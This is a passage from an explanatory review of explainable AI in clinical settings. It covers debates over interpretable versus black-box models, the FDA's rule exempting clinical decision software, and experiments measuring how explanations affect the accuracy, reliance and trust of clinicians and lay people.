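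Evidence is mixed on whether understandable models solve the problem. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, laypeople who could see a simple formula used the model no better than those who saw a black box. Doctors may react differently, but Hatherley and colleagues can't assume that being able to read a model will help doctors use it better. London also can't assume that a model will benefit patients because it is accurate.

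Clinicians may also be able to use understandable models without losing accuracy. Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models often match black boxes on structured medical data, and that developers who understand a model can improve the next version more easily. Blackman and Veerapen reply that understandable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them can't be more accurate than the best model overall. That is true, but developers can't choose from all possible models, and the best one they can find with limited data and time may well be simple.

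Hatherley and colleagues accept that hospitals may use black-box models, but they object to a general rule of preferring accuracy to interpretability. They concede that in many cases nobody can tell in advance which kind of model will help patients more. A trial comparing patients' health under both kinds would settle the question for a particular use.

### Responsibility, consent and fairness

Some objections to black-box models don't depend on how accurate the models are. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend towards one. They complain that many arguments for explainability treat a model without explanations as if it made decisions on its own, although in most proposals a clinician makes the decisions.

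A common objection is that clinicians have to answer for their decisions and can't if they don't know the reasons for a prediction they followed. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners, although many couldn't fully explain how a scanner works. On this view, a doctor is responsible for choosing a suitable tool, knowing its limits and deciding what to do with the result.

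This reply is less helpful when the model contradicts the doctor's diagnosis. One work in the review argues that the doctor then has no rational way to resolve the disagreement. An explanation might help by exposing an obvious mistake. Otherwise the doctor needs to know how often the model has been right when it disagreed with doctors in the past, not just its overall accuracy. A hospital could measure this without looking inside the model.

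Another objection is that patients can't give informed consent to treatment if nobody can tell them how the model produced its prediction. The usual reply is that consent requires patients to know the benefits and risks, not the mechanism. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors often diagnose conditions whose cause is unknown, or reach a diagnosis by ruling out everything else, and nobody argues that these patients can't consent to treatment.

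Critics also worry that a model will impose the values built into it on patients. If it ranks treatments by how much they prolong life, it may recommend the wrong one for a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering. Durán and Jongsma answer that the problem is the lack of choice, not the black box. A fully transparent model that recommended only the treatment that prolongs life the most would have the same problem. They suggest that the system list several suitable treatments, and that either the system or the doctor provide the risks and side effects, so that doctor and patient can discuss them.

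Patients may not value explanations above accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study with citizens' juries in which participants were less likely to do so in health care than in other settings.

The case for understanding how a model works is stronger when its predictions are used to allocate scarce treatment. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts kidney damage, which is used to decide which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. A patient who is denied a machine has a claim to know the rule and to challenge it. Babic and colleagues would use an understandable model in such cases, even if it were less accurate. For detecting irregular heartbeats, they would choose the more accurate black box.

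### The American rule on advice that clinicians can check

American law gives clinicians' ability to check a model's advice a direct legal effect. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs and devices, interprets the exemption. The agency issued the current version on 29 January 2026, three weeks after the one it replaced. The guidance isn't binding, but the law itself is. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

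1. It does not process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. It enables those professionals to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

The fourth criterion does not necessarily rule out black boxes, because the FDA reads "basis" broadly. It recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended patients and required inputs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should identify missing, corrupted or unexpected values for the individual patient.

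The guidance lists machine learning among the methods that a developer may summarise in this way. It adds that professionals will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. But it doesn't call for developers to reveal every step of the computation, and it warns against overloading users with information.

The agency says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time for a review. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. According to the National Law Review, earlier guidance treated urgency mainly as a reason for software to fail the third criterion.

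Software that gives only one recommendation would normally fail the third criterion, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if that recommendation is the only clinically appropriate one and the software meets the other criteria. The agency's examples show how a small change can bring software back under regulation.

| No enforcement of the device rules | Regulated as a device |
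|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of such a problem in the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |
| Drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image as well |

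The ten-year heart risk equation that Shah describes closely resembles the first example. A model that predicts death within 24 hours would probably count as a device, and so would the alert on the triage screen. A model that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how good its explanations are.

The rule mainly serves warranted trust. Most of the information it calls for helps a professional judge how well the software works and whether it suits the patient, much as a drug label does for a drug. Some of it also serves usefulness. For instance, a warning about an unexpected blood value could help a nurse catch a mishandled sample. The rule does little to help professionals understand the software's internals, since a developer can satisfy the recommendations with a summary of the method and its test results.

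The rule's weakness is that it depends on whether professionals could review the basis of a recommendation, not on whether they do. In the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people never opened a source. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis, but the exemption does not require evidence that users do so or that their decisions improve.

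## What happens when clinicians are shown explanations?

The FDA's exemption assumes that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation won't rely primarily on the recommendation. Experiments can test this, but most of those described so far used crowd workers or students. Clinicians know more about the subject, so they may be better at recognising a bad explanation. They may also gain less from a good one, because they had already noticed what it describes.

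### Skin conditions, with and without medical training

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. In the first, 623 lay people decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. The researchers chose photographs so that the AI model classified ten correctly and two incorrectly. In the second, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which could show any of 34 conditions. The model's average accuracy on these was about 79%. Another 320 medical students also did the physicians' task.

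Each participant saw the model's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written rationale. The language model GPT-4V wrote the rationales to support the predictions of a separate image classifier, so they were post-hoc explanations. Because one group saw no explanation, the experiments can separate the usefulness of an explanation from that of the prediction. They also give some evidence about reliance, but they did not test whether participants understood the model.

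Lay people's average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with help. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

| Shown to lay people | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written rationale | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

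Explanations that helped more when the model was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as merely persuasive explanations would. Written rationales had the best overall result because the model was right on ten of every twelve photographs, but the overall differences between the four kinds of help were not significant. Wrong advice did reduce accuracy significantly more with a rationale than without one. If people responded the same way to a less accurate model, rationales would do worse than the prediction alone once the model was right less than about 58% of the time.

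Most of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Because these made up half of the photographs, accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point. The help therefore reduced false alarms but hardly improved the detection of cancer.

When the model was right, lay people did better with rationales than with heat maps or similar images, and the advantage was most noticeable among explanations that three dermatologists had rated as low quality. Xu and colleagues call this misplaced trust, although they inferred it from people's accuracy, not their attitudes. The rationales rarely included signs that were not in the picture, but often included signs that were only partly present or hard to make out. In one case the model misclassified an unusual mole as a melanoma, and the rationale was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half".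 A lay reader can check that the mole is uneven, but doesn't know how uneven a harmless mole can be.

The physicians had a much harder task. Without help, their first diagnosis was right for 11.5% of the photographs. This rose by 25.8 percentage points with the bare prediction and by 17.7 with a written rationale, the smallest gain of the four. The experiment gives no sign that rationales helped physicians more than the bare prediction did, but it also doesn't show that rationales made them less accurate, because the 8.1-point difference was not significant.

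Rationales improved the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy. The correlation between the two was close to zero (0.08) without help and 0.49 with rationales. Rationales improved the match even when the model was wrong, whereas the other kinds of help made it worse in those cases. This could be useful because a physician who recognises a doubtful diagnosis can send the patient to a dermatologist.

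### Were the physicians harder to mislead?

When the model was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, and Xu and colleagues conclude that their training protected them. But the physicians were right about only one photograph in nine to begin with, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the model's wrong diagnosis would show no change in accuracy. To find out whether physicians resisted the advice, researchers would have to count how often physicians switched to the model's diagnosis.

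The physicians also made little use of correct advice. With the model's help, their first diagnosis was correct about 33% of the time on average, compared with about 79% for the model. Many seem to have listed the model's suggestion below their first choice, because the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis rose from 16.1% to about 60%.

Lay people chose between two options, so they could guess correctly half the time, while physicians who guessed would almost never be right. The difference between the two groups therefore reflects the tasks as well as medical training. The medical students are a better comparison for the physicians. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were right only in cases where the model was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among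 physicians.

This measure has a weakness too, because it may class skilled people as independent even if they are just as willing to follow advice. Their knowledge makes them more likely to solve a case that the model gets wrong. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate at the start (65.8% compared with 72.5%). Xu and colleagues take it to mean that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That is plausible, but the difference in accuracy may partly result from how the measure defines deference.

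The experiments also varied when participants saw the model's advice. Some made their own diagnosis and then saw the model's. Others saw the model's advice from the start, and later reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. The order did not affect final accuracy. But among physicians who received rationales, the share of deferential participants was 19 points higher when the advice came first. Among lay people it was about 8 points higher on average, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's.

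*Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026 under a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The figures for lay people appear to be unchanged. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives a gain of about 13% with rationales when the model was right and a loss of about 21% when it was wrong. Accounts of the published version state the results for physicians more firmly than the preprint does. Zewe's article for MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction, but in the preprint the difference between the prediction alone and the rationales could have been due to chance.

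### Radiologists and three formats of advice

Specialists working in their own field may get more from a rationale than primary care physicians did when they diagnosed skin conditions. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, and typed the answer freely. One group had no help, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

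- a short answer with a single diagnosis and little or no reasoning
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a brief justification
- a step-by-step account of the reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

The study measured usefulness and reliance. Radiologists "followed" the model if their diagnosis matched the model's or the first entry on the list. Where the table gives a range, the figure depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

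| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first entry) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant, and it was significantly larger than the gain from the short answer, by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice the model's mistakes. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the short answer, because radiologists followed about the same share of wrong diagnoses with the reasoning as with the short answer.

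Part of the advantage came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate by 5 points, or one case in 20. If radiologists follow about nine in ten right diagnoses, that extra right diagnosis could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning after adjusting for the correctness of the advice. But they found no significant effect when they compared only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists were right in about 94% of these cases with the reasoning, 96% with the list, 90% with the short answer and 78% without help. This comparison leaves out the cases in which the advice differed most, so it may miss a real benefit.

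The radiologists did not seem to judge the advice by the quality of its reasoning. When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis with faulty step-by-step reasoning, they followed it 94% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the reasoning. The faulty reasoning may also have pointed them to the right part of the case.

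The list of five diagnoses led radiologists to settle on an answer too early, although doctors draw up such lists to avoid doing so. The first entry was wrong in seven cases, but radiologists still gave it as their answer in well over half of their judgements on those cases, even though the second entry was right in three of them. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities.

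Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so their ratings would have given a hospital no reason to prefer the step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning brought radiologists closer to the model's performance, but GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any of the groups.

The best time to show the advice is unclear. Spitzer and colleagues cite an experiment in which general practitioners diagnosed more accurately when they received suggestions before forming their own ideas, but gained little from later suggestions. This conflicts with the recommendation from the dermatology experiments. Early advice may anchor a doctor to a wrong diagnosis, but a doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis may not change it in response to later advice.

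### Small gains on average, and losses for some

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which ten sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, estimated gestational age, or how far a pregnancy had advanced, from images. They were helped by a model that explains its predictions by comparison with typical examples. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the model's predictions and 14.3 days when they also saw explanations.

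The prediction therefore accounts for 7.8 of the 9.2 days of improvement. The further 1.4-day reduction was not significant, but with only ten participants the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Explanations raised the sonographers' confidence but had no significant effect on their trust or reliance. Because the study measured usefulness and trust separately, it shows that people can feel more confident without trusting the model more or estimating much better.

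A larger study of dermatologists did find a significant benefit. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports on 76 dermatologists who diagnosed melanoma first with a model's predictions and then with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising melanomas and harmless moles, was 79.9% with the predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. The gain of 2.8 points is measured against predictions alone, so it excludes the benefit of the predictions themselves.

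Individual results varied a good deal around the average. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists became more accurate, 20 became less accurate and 22 did not change. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because each dermatologist diagnosed a limited number of cases. But if some clinicians really do worse with explanations, a hospital would want to identify them before showing explanations to everyone.

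In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted an AI system and their own diagnoses significantly more when the system explained its predictions in dermatological terms than when it gave predictions alone. This comparison isolates the effect of the explanations on trust, but it doesn't show whether the trust was warranted.

### Heat maps from deliberately biased models

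In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with sudden breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw a chest X-ray and other information about each patient. Some of the models they used were ordinary, and others were deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

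Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points if it came with heat maps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points if it came with heat maps. The heat maps reduced this loss by only about a fifth, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

A heat map from a biased model could highlight parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, so an attentive clinician could notice the fault, but the heat maps didn't help most clinicians. The experiment measured usefulness, but it also bears on understanding, because clinicians who had learned from the heat map what the model was using should have ignored its advice. The result agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' finding that explanations do little to reveal a false cue that nobody suspects.

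Clinicians may also not look more closely at explanations when a model's advice is unsafe. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations in such cases. The paper also describes an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heat maps, alone or with numerical details, did not reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions. People had designed those explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation method can't be the reason.

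### Why favourable reviews prove less than they seem to

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging models. A simple count of the results is encouraging.

| What researchers assessed | Studies | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 |
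| Whether clinicians found the explanation useful for their work | 22 | 20 |
| Protection against wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

The row on understanding mostly concerns whether clinicians found the explanation clear, not whether they understood the model's internals. In one of the studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood explanations.

Many of the positive results on decisions don't show that explanations helped, because the review accepted studies that compared an explained prediction with no model at all. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with heat maps as well. Ud Din and colleagues list the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive effects on diagnosis. They also note that the rise from 87.7% to 88.5% was not significant, and that 31% of the changes neurosurgeons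 made after seeing the explanations were wrong.

In 20 of the 51 studies, researchers asked clinicians to rate explanations but had no comparison with what the same clinicians would have thought or done without them. High ratings may reflect a good model, a pleasant interface or politeness towards the researchers. Even when each clinician works first with predictions alone and then with explanations, practice on the first set of cases may improve performance on the second. Researchers can avoid this by varying the order or assigning clinicians to separate groups.

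Most of the studies were also small, with ten or fewer clinicians in 33 of the 51. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, and several of these had disappointing results. In one, 45 physicians in an emergency department did not change their diagnoses when they received predictions with heat maps during routine work. In another, on breast cancer diagnosis, more detailed explanations reduced 28 clinicians' understanding and accuracy and did not affect their trust.

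Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that use examples, such as similar cases or evidence for and against a diagnosis. They suggest that these make clinicians compare alternatives instead of passively looking at a highlighted region. The evidence for this is still limited. The largest of the supporting studies had 118 participants, who were not experts, and two studies that reported protection against wrong predictions had 10 and 16 clinicians. In one of those two, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiments, however, similar images made lay people slightly more vulnerable to wrong predictions than heat maps did.

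A broader review raises a similar doubt about trust. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that 57 of 140 studies measured trust. Of these, 41 used people's own reports and 17 observed behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the model, with some studies using more than one method. Only six checked whether trust matched the model's performance, which is necessary to judge whether the trust was warranted. A review's finding that explanations increased trust therefore usually means that clinicians said they trusted the model more.

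Clinicians' reported trust and preferences can vary with the presentation of an explanation alone. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung diseases with advice from a conversational system, explained through a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors trusted the highlighted text most and preferred it to the other formats, while the decision tree took the least mental effort and the flowchart took the most time. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats.

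The experiment measured trust and usefulness, but everyone saw an explanation, so it compared only formats. Doctors chose from three possible answers and were right 97.5% of the time with a reliable system and 95.5% with a less reliable one, which left little room for any format to improve their decisions. A harder task might have shown differences between the formats.

### What clinicians ask for

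Interviews show what clinicians think would help them, a question that experiments often leave out. Clinicians can also describe how their trust forms, but interviews don't measure whether that trust is warranted or whether an explanation improves care.

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 staff who care for people with HIV in South Carolina, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and social workers. The participants tried a mock-up that showed a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer controls the virus, along with a feature attribution made with LIME. The risk levels were preset instead of live predictions, so the trust participants expressed could not depend on the model's accuracy.

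Participants wanted explanations most when the model's prediction differed from their own judgment. One said they might click to see why if the system rated a patient as high risk and their own impression was moderate or low, but probably wouldn't if the two agreed. This makes sense when time is limited, because an explanation can change a decision most easily when the two disagree. But a clinician who reads explanations only then will miss cases in which both are wrong, or in which the model is right for a bad reason that will matter for later patients.

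Several participants cared more about what to do next than about the risk itself. One said the patient's viral load was enough to judge the risk, and added, "I need something to intervene on." The same person imagined a risk of 67% broken down into shares for drug use, missed medication and homelessness, so that a social worker could try to find the patient a home. Another participant said that if transport problems made up half of a patient's risk, that would be the problem to fix first.

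These clinicians wanted to use an explanation of the model to explain the patient's illness. Housing may well affect whether someone takes their medication, but a social worker can't infer from homelessness's large contribution to the model's prediction how far the risk would fall if the patient had a home.

Some requests were simpler, such as dates for the patient's visits. The mock-up only numbered the visits, so participants couldn't tell when a test had taken place or whether a record of drug use was years old. Dates would help them notice when the model was relying on outdated information, and adding them wouldn't require a new explanation method. Some participants also asked for the weight of each factor, while another had little interest in the weights.

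*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports similar wishes among psychologists at a Danish online clinic. The psychologists used invented patient records to try out a model that predicts from questionnaires which of four treatments a person needs, for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. They valued a chart showing how uncertain each prediction was and a list of the answers that counted for and against it. The model also grouped its inputs into scores like those the psychologists already used, which made the explanations easier to read.

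The study found that the psychologists trusted the model only within limits. They were willing to use it for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, as long as a separate safeguard flagged any risk of suicide. For more complicated cases, they wanted the model to use what patients wrote in their own words as well as their questionnaire answers. They also asked for continuing evidence of how well the model performed, which an explanation of a single prediction can't provide.
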